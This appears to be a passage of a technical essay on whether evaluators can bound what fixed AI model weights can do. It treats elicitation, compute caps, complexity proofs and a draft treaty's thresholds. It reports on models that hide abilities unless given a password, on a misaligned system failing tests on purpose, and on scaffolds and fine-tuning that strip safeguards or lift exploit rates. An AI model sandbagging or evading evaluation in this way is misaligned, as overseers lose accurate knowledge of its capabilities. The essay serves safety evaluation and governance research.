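The more serious problem is that each band contains whichever models happened to use that many tokens, so the line averages different models at different points. Suppose a strong model scores 70% with 10,000 tokens and 80% with 100,000, while a weak one scores 50% with 100,000 and 60% with a million. Both gain ten points from a tenfold increase, but the averages for the three bands are 70%, 65% and 60%, so the combined line falls.

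Averaging the ten best scores in each band adds another distortion. The average covers only the strongest results in a crowded band but every result in a band with four. If few models use very large numbers of tokens, the line will bend down at the high-token end even if no model's own curve does.

Testing for a limit requires following a single model across many budgets. Ruiloba Portilla comes closest when he compares two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one, which took about nine times as much compute to train, scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of tool use. However, his analysis of how fast each model improves uses only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort, and two points can't show whether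 a curve is flattening. McFadyen and colleagues did follow single models, and they found growth up to the cap on the cyber tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data are sparse and don't cover repeated sampling. The data reasonably support the claim that models with more training compute tend to score higher for the same number of tokens, but they don't show that any particular model has reached a limit.

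### Boundaries at a fixed amount of training compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied how well a model can do given the compute used in its pretraining, the long first stage of training. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, many of them fine-tuned versions of the same original. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. At 10^24 operations, this score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

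The paper then checked whether boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is better evidence of a stable limit than one model's plateau, because many developers had been trying to raise scores on these benchmarks with different training methods.

In mathematics, however, the boundary kept rising. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. As a ceiling for models of that size, the early mathematics estimate would have been about 90 points too low.

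About 2% of models score above the boundary by design, so it isn't a ceiling even where it is stable. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training could raise it, which they would notice only when later models exceeded it. A claim about fixed weights also needs data in which the inference method varies, but these benchmark scores came from a standard testing procedure. They show how much people gained by changing the training while the inference method stayed roughly the same. We therefore can't infer from a stable boundary on GPQA, one of the four, how high any of those models could score with a new scaffold.

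### Estimating how much a search has missed

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies capture–recapture to prompts. Ecologists use this technique to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The more species an expedition has seen only once, the more it has probably missed.

They break prompts into units, which are short instructions such as "no filler words" that may improve a model's performance. Three sources, called samplers, can supply the units: advice found online, suggestions from a language model, and the changes made by GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. Spangher and colleagues count how often each unit turns up and estimate the total number with

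estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Here S is the number of different units found so far, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. Suppose a search has found 40 units, of which 10 turned up once and 5 twice. The estimate is

40 + (10 × 9) / (2 × 6) = 47.5

so about seven or eight units are still missing. If 20 of the 40 had turned up only once, the estimate would be about 72. The formula tends to err on the low side, because it gives the smallest total that is consistent with the counts.

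How much the missing units would improve the score matters more than how many there are. To estimate this improvement, Spangher and colleagues add the discovered units to a prompt one at a time, fit a curve to the scores, and extend it to the estimated total number of units. The score at the end of the curve is their estimate of the best that this kind of search could reach.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Spangher and colleagues' search scored 0.64 with the model Qwen3-8B after 16,700 calls to the model. GEPA, using the same weights, scored 0.40 after 600 calls, 0.53 after 2,400 and 0.57 after 16,700. Someone who had seen only GEPA's scores might have expected little further improvement.

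The estimated ceiling depends on where the units come from. Spangher and colleagues state that it covers only what their declared samplers might still find, "not what no sampling process could ever find". For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 when Qwen3-8B suggested the units and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Similarly, an ecologist can't use a catch to estimate how many fish were small enough to escape through the net.

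The estimate also depends on how closely two differently worded instructions must match to count as the same unit. With strict matching, nearly every unit is new and the supply seems endless. Looser matching gives estimated totals of about 190 to 550, depending on the benchmark.

Missing units may also improve the score more than the fitted curve implies. On four of the five benchmarks the team checked, units found only once improved the score more than units found at least three times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for units found once and 0.004 for those found at least three times. Units that nobody has found yet are probably more like the rare ones. The single short instruction "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on arithmetic problems by 61 points. The formula can estimate how many instructions are missing, but not whether any of them has an effect that large.

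Spangher and colleagues tested their ceilings by fitting the curve to the early part of a search and checking whether later prompts scored above the ceiling. Their 95% confidence ceilings should have failed at most 5% of the time, but they failed 27% of the time. They then required each ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already seen, and used only fits with at least eight data points. These changes reduced the failure rate to 2.4% for predictions up to eight units ahead. But on five of the six benchmarks, the corrected ceiling was just the best score seen so far, so it allowed for no improvement from the missing units.

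Capture–recapture is more useful as a check on how thorough a search has been. More samples from the same source are unlikely to help if new samples keep repeating units the testers already have, but if new units keep appearing, the testers stopped too early. The check doesn't cover changes to a prompt's tone, or new tools, scaffolds and sampling methods, because none of these consist of units the samplers could draw.

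### Fine-tuning as a stronger test than prompting

Prompt search works only if a person or program proposes the right words. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on this, because the training algorithm calculates how to change the weights to make the desired answers more likely. Often it needs to change very few of them. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover abilities that models had learned to hide unless given a password. If a model still fails at a task after good training on it, it seems unlikely that a clever prompt would make the original weights succeed.

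This argument doesn't establish a ceiling, because some inference methods can outperform fine-tuning. In Karan and Du's tests on MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini scored about ten points higher with power sampling from its original weights than after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A tester who took the fine-tuned score as the limit would have set the limit too low even for an existing method, on the skill that the training was meant to improve.

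Fine-tuning also needs examples of success, or at least a way to reward it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can supply training examples for known types of software vulnerability but not for types that nobody has discovered. The same applies to any skill in which a model exceeds human experts. Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked examples, but it stalls if every attempt fails. If Sun and colleagues had stopped training on their factory puzzles at that point, their result would have looked like good evidence that the model couldn't learn the task.

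A fine-tuned model needs as much inference compute as the original would, because training doesn't remove the limits on what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass. Testers would therefore need to run the fine-tuned model with large token budgets and good scaffolds, and pay for both the fine-tuning and the inference.

A success after fine-tuning may overstate what the original weights could do, because the training may have taught the skill. For a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, this overestimate errs toward caution. Users of published weights can also fine-tune them, and Shah and colleagues note that fine-tuning easily removes a model's safeguards. They recommend testing versions of a model with no safeguards suppressing its abilities.

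### Why testing doesn't give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that better testing can't solve the basic problem, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. They also point out that a model can learn from its prompt, so even if it fails every component of a dangerous task in testing, a user might supply material that teaches it the missing skills.

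The evidence from token budgets, prompt searches and fine-tuning supports Barnett and Thiergart's main point, because each measurement covers at best the methods that one search procedure might have found. They limit their claim to tests that judge a model by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out ceilings that come from how a task was built, such as the guessing bound for a random code.

They also hold that a failure to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the model fell short. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, gives the example of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Better scaffolds could still improve GPT-2, but hardly anyone expects one to make it capable of causing a catastrophe. The report concludes that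 an argument that a model is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe can be strong if developers demonstrate a large margin of safety. That margin shrinks as models improve, and a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

### Ceilings for a named actor

Barnett and Thiergart concede that a weaker claim is enough for one important purpose. To prevent misuse, evaluators don't need to know everything the weights could do, only what an attacker could get from them. That suggests a ceiling of this form:

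> Until date D, nobody in group G who spends at most effort E will get these weights to succeed at task T with probability above p.

The group might be criminals who can spend a million dollars and can use the model only through a text service. The claim is partly a forecast about people, so evidence about their skills, money and access is relevant, as well as evidence about the model. Evaluators can test the claim by giving the developer's staff advantages the group lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task and a larger computing budget. If the staff still fail, the group probably will too.

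This depends on evaluators keeping their advantages. If attackers steal the weights, they can do most of what the evaluators did, and they may have more time. Evaluators also can't be confident of outperforming a national government, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart accept the approach in principle but think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important capabilities or ways of causing harm.

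Shah and colleagues similarly want evaluators to find what a model can do with about as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would make. A conservative rule would have evaluators put in more quality-adjusted effort than the attacker, but they think this is probably excessive. When they test safeguards, they compensate for an attacker's greater effort in other ways, such as giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards.

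The approach doesn't work if the danger comes from the model itself. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might use abilities that human testers had failed to bring out, and it might fail tests on purpose. An estimate of a human group's effort therefore doesn't bound what such a system could do. Fine-tuning may expose deliberate failure on tasks for which people have training data, but not on tasks that no person can do.

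#### How large a margin

A margin has to cover the difference between the evaluators' methods and those that the actor may have by date D. The part of that difference that comes from using more tokens is easy to measure. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a developer had measured 2 hours at the lower budget and considered 10 hours dangerous. The margin would have looked fivefold, but raising the budget to 50 million tokens would have taken the model past 10 hours without any new method.

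Evaluators can avoid this mistake by measuring up to the largest budget the actor could afford. AISI is trying to define a minimum budget for an informative test by checking whether the model has stopped completing harder tasks as its compute increases. This would improve on a single fixed budget, although evaluators can still mistake a temporary plateau for the end of growth.

The rest of the margin covers methods that nobody in the group has yet, and there is no reliable way to calculate how large it should be. On CyberSecEval 2, a margin of 60 percentage points would have been too small, because the new scaffold added 66 at the first attempt. Developers could instead express the margin in task difficulty and require the model to fail at tasks far easier than the dangerous one. GPT-2 is a convincing case because it fails at so many easy tasks.

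Developers have also used margins of time and computation for models that are still improving. Shah and colleagues describe safety buffers measured in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer chooses a test that a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous, to leave time to prepare safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart report that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and the Google DeepMind framework of that time both explicitly discussed such a buffer.

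They doubt that these buffers are reliable, because a model may not succeed at the easier task before the dangerous one. A better elicitation method could make it succeed at both at once. This objection is especially important for a fixed model, since only new methods can raise its performance.

#### Why the ceiling needs an expiry date

A group's budget buys more computation as prices fall. Suppose a dangerous task requires ten times as much computation as a group can afford, and the price of running the model halves every year. The group could afford the task after about three years and four months, even if it never found a better method. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI ability has fallen about 73-fold per year. That rate is too fast to apply to a fixed model, because most of the savings may come from newer models that need less computation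 for the same score.

A new method can make a ceiling out of date before its expiry date, so the developer should retest by that date at the latest. If a scaffold published next month doubles scores on related tasks, the developer should retest immediately. A company that runs its own model can retest it, then restrict access or withdraw the model if the ceiling no longer holds.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can repeat the test but can't withdraw the weights, so an expiry date on the ceiling doesn't let it reconsider the decision. The group G then includes everyone who has a copy, now or later. A ceiling based on one actor's present effort therefore can't justify publication by itself. The developer would need a margin large enough to cover all future methods and cheaper computation, and the measurements so far don't show how large that is.

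## Whether a compute cap can certify a ceiling

A measured ceiling for a named actor goes out of date as the actor's budget buys more computation. A compute cap, an enforced maximum on the inference compute available for a task, would stop that growth. Together with a proof about the task, it could certify a ceiling. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can spend more than C compute on the task with these weights.
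2. Every method that uses these weights and succeeds with probability above p needs more than C compute.
3. Somebody has proved that need, and has not just inferred it from the failure of known methods.

If compute is capped and every method that exceeds p needs more compute than the cap allows, then p is a ceiling. Proving that they need that much lets people know p is a ceiling, even for methods nobody has invented.

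### What the cap has to count

A compute limit on each run doesn't limit the total compute used on a task. Suppose the owner of the twelve-digit code has published its hash, and a service stops every run after a million hashes. A user can start a million runs, give each a different range of codes and cover all 10^12. Work that can't be divided this way can still continue across runs if each run saves notes for the next. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with more than three million short calls, so a limit on tokens per call would not have stopped it. An enforcer has to add up the compute used across all runs on a task. The operator of a text service can't easily do this, because a user can spread related requests over several accounts or companies.

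A limit on speed is also too weak, because a system running at 10^20 operations per second, the rate in Aguirre's example, performs 10^24 operations in under three hours. Aguirre's licence for a fixed number of operations comes closer to a real cap, as long as nobody can combine licences.

A compute cap is harder to enforce on work done in advance. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman showed how a stored table can replace most of a search. De, Trevisan and Tulsiani explain the method for a permutation in *Time space tradeoffs for attacks against one-way functions and PRGs*. A permutation is a function f that maps each number in a range to a number in the same range, with no two inputs sharing an output. The attacker wants to find the input that gives a known output y. In the simplest case, applying f repeatedly visits all 10^12 numbers before returning to the start. The attacker goes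 round this loop once and stores every millionth number, along with the stored number before it. To invert y, the attacker applies f until a stored number comes up, jumps back to the previous stored number, and applies f again until reaching the number just before y. This takes about a million steps instead of up to a trillion.

Building the table takes about a trillion steps, but the same table works for every later y, so attackers can spread the work over many uses, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019) point out in *The Function-Inversion Problem*. For functions that aren't permutations, such as most hashes, the best known method needs a larger table and more time, each growing as N^(2/3) for N possible inputs. For the twelve-digit code, that is roughly 100 million entries and 100 million steps. A cap of a billion hashes would limit simple guessing to a 0.1% chance of success, but it would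 not stop an attacker who already had the table.

A limit on outside information would cover the table, because the table's bits count towards B. The weights are also a kind of stored result. Training may have used far more computation than any single run, and a cap on inference compute does not limit what training stored in the weights.

The cap also has to include computation outside the model, because a scaffold can write a search program and run it on an ordinary computer, or send the problem to another company's solver. Liu lists tokens, elapsed time, memory, energy and tool costs as different ways to measure a budget, and a system can stay within one limit while exceeding another. To certify a ceiling, C has to cover every operation between the question and the answer, on any machine.

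A company that runs its own model could meet these conditions by disconnecting the system from outside networks, metering all its hardware and erasing its storage between tasks. The cap would then hold, though the service would be less useful than an ordinary one.

### Where a proof exists

#### Texts too long to write

The simplest proof uses output length. If a system may generate at most N tokens and no token is longer than L characters, it can't write a text longer than N × L characters. The ceiling for any task that requires a longer text is therefore zero, whatever the weights contain. For example, the shortest solution to the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that needs at least one token per move can't write it under a cap of a million tokens.

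This applies only if the model has to produce the text itself. It could instead use perhaps a hundred tokens to write a short program that prints all the moves, so a cap on tokens doesn't limit what the model can cause a computer to print.

#### Inverting a random permutation

Suppose someone draws a random permutation of N numbers after the whole system is complete, and the system can only submit inputs and see the outputs. By the same reasoning as the guessing bound, the system has a probability of about T/N of finding the input that produces a given output y within T queries.

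If the permutation existed before training, the weights might contain something like Hellman's table. Cryptographers allow for this by giving the attacker S bits of advice, which can be any information about the permutation, however long it took to compute. In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that Hellman's trade-off between advice and queries is essentially the best possible for permutations. His proof covers only values of T up to about √N, as *Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures* (2021) notes. De and colleagues extended it to all values. If a method inverts a fraction ε of the outputs, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

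S × T ≥ ε × N

The proof works by compression. There are N! permutations of N numbers, so a scheme that can describe any one of them needs at least log₂(N!) bits. A method that beat the bound would provide a shorter description, which is impossible. The proof counts only the advice and the queries and allows unlimited computation between queries, so it covers future methods as well as known ones.

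For a fixed model, S is the size of the weights file. Take the 8-billion-parameter model with its 128 billion bits, a cap of 10^24 operations and a permutation of N = 2^128 numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Each query takes at least one operation, so T is at most 10^24. The largest fraction the system can invert is then about

ε = (1.28 × 10^11 × 10^24) / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000. Yao's original range would not cover this case, because √N is only about 1.8 × 10^19.

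This figure isn't yet a certificate, because the hidden factors could change it substantially. If the exact theorem were weaker by one factor of log₂ N, which is 128, the limit would rise to about 5%. With two such factors, it would exceed 100% and rule nothing out. Somebody would have to work through the proof and calculate the constants.

On the other hand, the bound overstates what an attacker could do, because it allows advice that no feasible training could produce. De and colleagues explain that preparing the advice can't be expected to take much less than ε × N steps, which here is about 10^35. That is a hundred million times the 10^27 operations in Aguirre's example of a training limit. If training made at most 10^27 queries to the permutation, the chance of success would be about 3 in a trillion.

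An examiner can also make the advice nearly worthless by leaving part of the task undecided until after training. De and colleagues prove a version for a family of K permutations, from which a random key picks one. Up to the same hidden factors, the limit becomes

ε ≤ (S × T) / (K × N) + T / N

With K = 2^64, the first term is about 2 × 10^−23, so the weights hardly matter. The second term, about 3 × 10^−15, is the chance of success without any advice.

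This certificate holds only if anything a scaffold stores about the permutation counts towards S. With a single permutation and 10^24 queries, a table of about 43 terabytes would raise the limit to 1. The computer must also be classical. *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice* (Chung, Liao and Qian, 2019) reports that the known bound for permutations on quantum computers is only S × T² ≥ N, again up to hidden factors. With these numbers, S × T² is about 10^59, so the bound rules nothing out.

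The remaining condition is that the method can't use the permutation's internal design. Real ciphers have public designs, and an attacker may find a weakness in one. Nobody has proved that finding the secret key of AES-128, a widely used cipher, takes a large amount of computation. According to Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, the best known attack with a precomputed table needs about 2^86 steps, which is 77 times a cap of 10^24 operations, and a table of about the same size. But they can't rule out a method that needs only 2^64 steps and a table of size 2^64, and 2^64 steps is about 1/50,000 of the cap.

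#### A problem larger than the universe

A proof also exists for a problem whose full description is public. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, Stockmeyer and Meyer study how hard it is to decide whether a statement about whole numbers and finite sets of them is true. The statements are written in a formal language, which can express, for example, "for every finite set, some number is not in it". They measure computation by the number of gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. A circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10^125 gates, more than the number of protons that could be packed into the known universe. The same bound holds at 614 symbols for circuits that make random choices and need to be right with a probability of only 2/3.

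The result covers language models because any classical computation can be turned into a circuit. In De and colleagues' conversion, a program that runs for T steps with S stored bits becomes a circuit of roughly (S + T)² gates. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, that is about 10^48 gates, far fewer than 10^125 even after allowing for constant and logarithmic factors. So for any system under this cap, with any weights of this size, there is at least one sentence of up to 614 symbols that it has less than a 2/3 chance of getting right.

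This certifies a ceiling for a finite task, but only if the examiner may pick the worst sentence for each method. It doesn't show how many sentences are difficult, and the system might be right about every sentence anyone wants to check.

### Why most tasks have no such proof

#### Problems built to be difficult

Stockmeyer and Meyer's result belongs to a line of work that began in the 1960s with the time hierarchy theorem. The theorem states that for any reasonable time limit, some problem can be solved by a program in slightly more time, but not by any program within the limit.

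The proof builds such a problem. The input is the text of a program P that outputs yes or no. The correct answer is the opposite of P's output when P runs on its own text, or no if P doesn't finish within the time limit. No program D can solve this problem within the limit, because when the input is D's own text, the correct answer is the opposite of D's output. A slower program can solve it by simulating P and keeping track of the time, which takes slightly longer than the limit.

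This technique, called diagonalisation, produces tasks that are certainly difficult but not useful, because they consist of contradicting programs' answers about themselves. The theorem also guarantees only that each program fails on particular inputs, which differ between programs, so it doesn't supply one question on which every method fails.

Theorists can sometimes extend the result to problems that nobody designed to be hard, by showing that such a problem can express any computation of a certain length. A fast way to solve it would then also solve the artificial problem quickly. This works for many logical languages and some games. Stockmeyer and Meyer explain that few expect it to work for NP problems, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because these don't seem able to express such long computations. Finding a short formal proof and recovering a cipher key from known messages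 are NP problems.

#### What is known about circuits

The other approach is to show directly that a function needs a large circuit. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that nearly all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. His counting argument doesn't identify any of these functions, and researchers have made little progress on specific ones. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reports that nobody has found an explicit function in NP that provably needs a circuit larger than a constant times n. The best constant is 3.1, which Li and Yang proved in 2021, up from 3 in 1984.

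For an input of 1,000 bits, a typical function needs about 10^298 gates, but the best proven lower bound for an explicit function in NP is about 3,100. Such a bound could show that a task needs more than 10^24 operations only if the input had about 3 × 10^23 bits or more. The next improvement theorists discuss would not help either. According to *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (2026), a strong enough result about a restricted kind of circuit would raise the constant from about 3.1 to 3.9.

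Where a bound exists, it can be practical. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* makes several known proofs constructive, so anyone who has a circuit that is too small can find an input on which it fails. If there were a similar result for a dangerous task, a regulator could take any proposed system that obeys the cap and find a question it gets wrong. So far this works only for circuits that are tiny compared with language models.

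The same barrier applies to the permutation bound. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan show that improving Yao's bound for general functions would also prove new circuit bounds, which may explain why nobody has improved the bound since 1990.

#### Tasks with a stored answer

Stockmeyer and Meyer counted gates instead of time because a machine with a built-in table of answers can solve any finite problem in the time it takes to read the question. The measure has to include the table, or no finite problem would count as difficult. This makes a bound possible for their sentences, because there are about 10^1097 strings of 610 symbols, far too many to list. But a single fixed question needs only one table entry, so there is always a very short program that answers it correctly.

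To certify a ceiling for a fixed question, someone has to prove that no program of at most B bits, given access to the model's weights, produces the answer within C operations. This claim concerns the quantity that determines how long Levin's universal search takes, and nobody knows how to prove such claims for ordinary questions.

Multiplication needs too little compute for a cap to rule it out. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes fewer than 10,000 simple steps. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion operations. Generating one token therefore takes more than a million times as much compute as the whole multiplication, so any cap that lets the model write a sentence also leaves enough compute to run a program that multiplies. Only a limit on output length gives a ceiling. If a token holds at most three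 digits, a 100-digit product takes at least 34 tokens, so a model limited to 30 can't write it out. That limit would also prevent the model from doing nearly every other task.

If a mathematical statement has a formal proof, a program that already contains the proof can print it in about as many steps as the proof has symbols. A ceiling that covers every method can therefore come only from showing that the shortest proof is too long to write under the cap. Logicians can construct statements for which this is true, such as one that means, in effect, "This sentence has no proof in this system of fewer than a billion symbols". If the sentence had such a proof, the system would prove something false, so in a sound system every proof of it has at least a billion symbols. But this argument convinces a reader in a few lines that the sentence is true, and it can be written as a short proof in a slightly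 stronger formal system. For statements that mathematicians want to settle, nobody knows how to show that all proofs are long.

Most certificates would therefore have to rely on an unproved assumption about difficulty. Cryptography has relied on such assumptions for decades, and people trust ciphers because experts have tried hard to break them and published the results. A similar assumption about planning an attack or designing a pathogen would have much weaker support, because few people have studied how little computation these tasks need with a particular set of weights.

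### How a cap wears out

Without a proof, the best estimate of what a task needs is the amount that the best known method uses. Better methods reduce that amount, while a proved need never falls. If the amount falls by a constant factor each year, the cap lasts for

years = log(current need / cap) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose the cap is one twentieth of what the best method needs today and efficiency triples every year. The cap then lasts log 20 / log 3, or about 2.7 years. A cap at one thousandth of the current need would last 6.3 years.

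The threefold rate is a published estimate of a different quantity, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which cites earlier research on trends for the figure. The table compares it with two other published rates.

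| Yearly gain | What it measures | Source | Life of a cap at 1/20 of the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Training compute for a given ability, with new models | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | Combined effect of later methods, including fine-tuning, in training compute | Lifland and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 73-fold | Cost of a given score on an index of ability, with new models | Ruiloba Portilla | 0.7 years |

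None of these rates measures how quickly people find cheaper ways to do a task with unchanged weights. The first and third mostly reflect new models. The tenfold rate comes closer, but it includes changes to the weights. The 73-fold rate also depends heavily on how the ability levels are combined. It is a median across levels, while Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average is about 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without the lowest level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which weakens a cap set in dollars but not one set in operations.

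Only isolated comparisons exist for unchanged weights. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter roughly halved the number of tokens. Both harnesses were available on the same day, so this factor of two doesn't give a yearly rate. To measure a yearly rate, researchers could keep an open-weight model and a set of tasks fixed, and record each year the least compute with which any known method reaches, say, 50% success. Until somebody does this, the figure of 2.7 years is an illustration rather than a forecast.

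Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Such a jump would use up two thirds of the 2.7 years at once. A new scaffold can have an even larger effect if it solves a task that no earlier method could solve at any compute budget people had tried.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

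The treaty's purpose is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three limits on the computation used in training:

| Total operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Ban on training runs |
| Above 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model |
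| Above 10^22 | Training only with approval and monitoring |

All three caps apply to making or changing models, and the treaty sets no similar cap on running them. It requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility, but inspectors there are meant to distinguish training from permitted uses such as running existing models. Smaller clusters can run without monitoring. In theory, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, they could generate 130 billion tokens, the number OpenAI's agents used for the Navier–Stokes proof, in about 19 days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about six months.

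Light fine-tuning also remains possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of 10^22 operations could train that same model on about 17 billion tokens without approval. In the elicitation experiments, adjusting only thousands of parameters recovered most of a hidden ability, so this allowance is probably much more than most elicitation requires.

Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to undermine the thresholds. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, somebody could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 limit after about a year and a half. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would have an international body update its thresholds as new techniques appeared. Scher and colleagues also allow updates. In an emergency,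 the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and any council member could veto approval.

They would also restrict the research itself. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous systems. They think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. They also warn that a major innovation making much better use of inference could threaten the agreement with little notice.

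But the treaty's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". So it would not cover new prompts, scaffolds or sampling methods, although these could make existing weights more capable. This is a gap if the aim is to limit fixed models. The technical body could narrow it, because its head can also change the boundaries of restricted research, subject to the same approval. A ban on research into these methods would be very difficult to enforce, since anybody with access to a model can try a new prompt.

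The omission follows from the plan's aim to stop dangerous models from being trained. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already existed, governments would have to control inference as well. The thresholds are therefore not meant to certify what existing models can't do.

### The case for a cap without a certificate

A cap can reduce risk even if nobody can prove how much compute the task needs. Every method that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so lowering C can never raise the capability ceiling and may lower it a great deal. Suppose an attacker can check whether an attempt succeeded and has a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Cutting the allowed attempts from 10,000 to 100 reduces the attacker's chance of success from about 63% to 1%. An attacker who found a better method might undo this reduction.

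Caps also work best against compute-heavy use, which has produced some of the most striking results. Ten thousand agents working for days need a lot of hardware, which is expensive and hard to hide. In AISI's tests, no model completed the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have stopped every successful run.

Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about training. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the number of training operations, which people can count. Since setting the limit too high could be disastrous, they choose a low one. They compare their limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty made it harder to develop larger warheads, and its numerical limit left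 less room for dispute than a description would have.

The strongest objection to a compute cap is that it would also restrict legitimate users. Longer programming jobs need more tokens just as longer attacks do, so a cap that stops a 20-hour attack probably also stops a 20-hour programming job. A company could exempt customers it has checked, but the cap would then be only as effective as those checks.

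A company that runs its own model can lower the compute cap when someone publishes a better inference method. Once the company has published the weights, only governments could enforce a cap, by controlling the chips. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than the controls on training that they propose.
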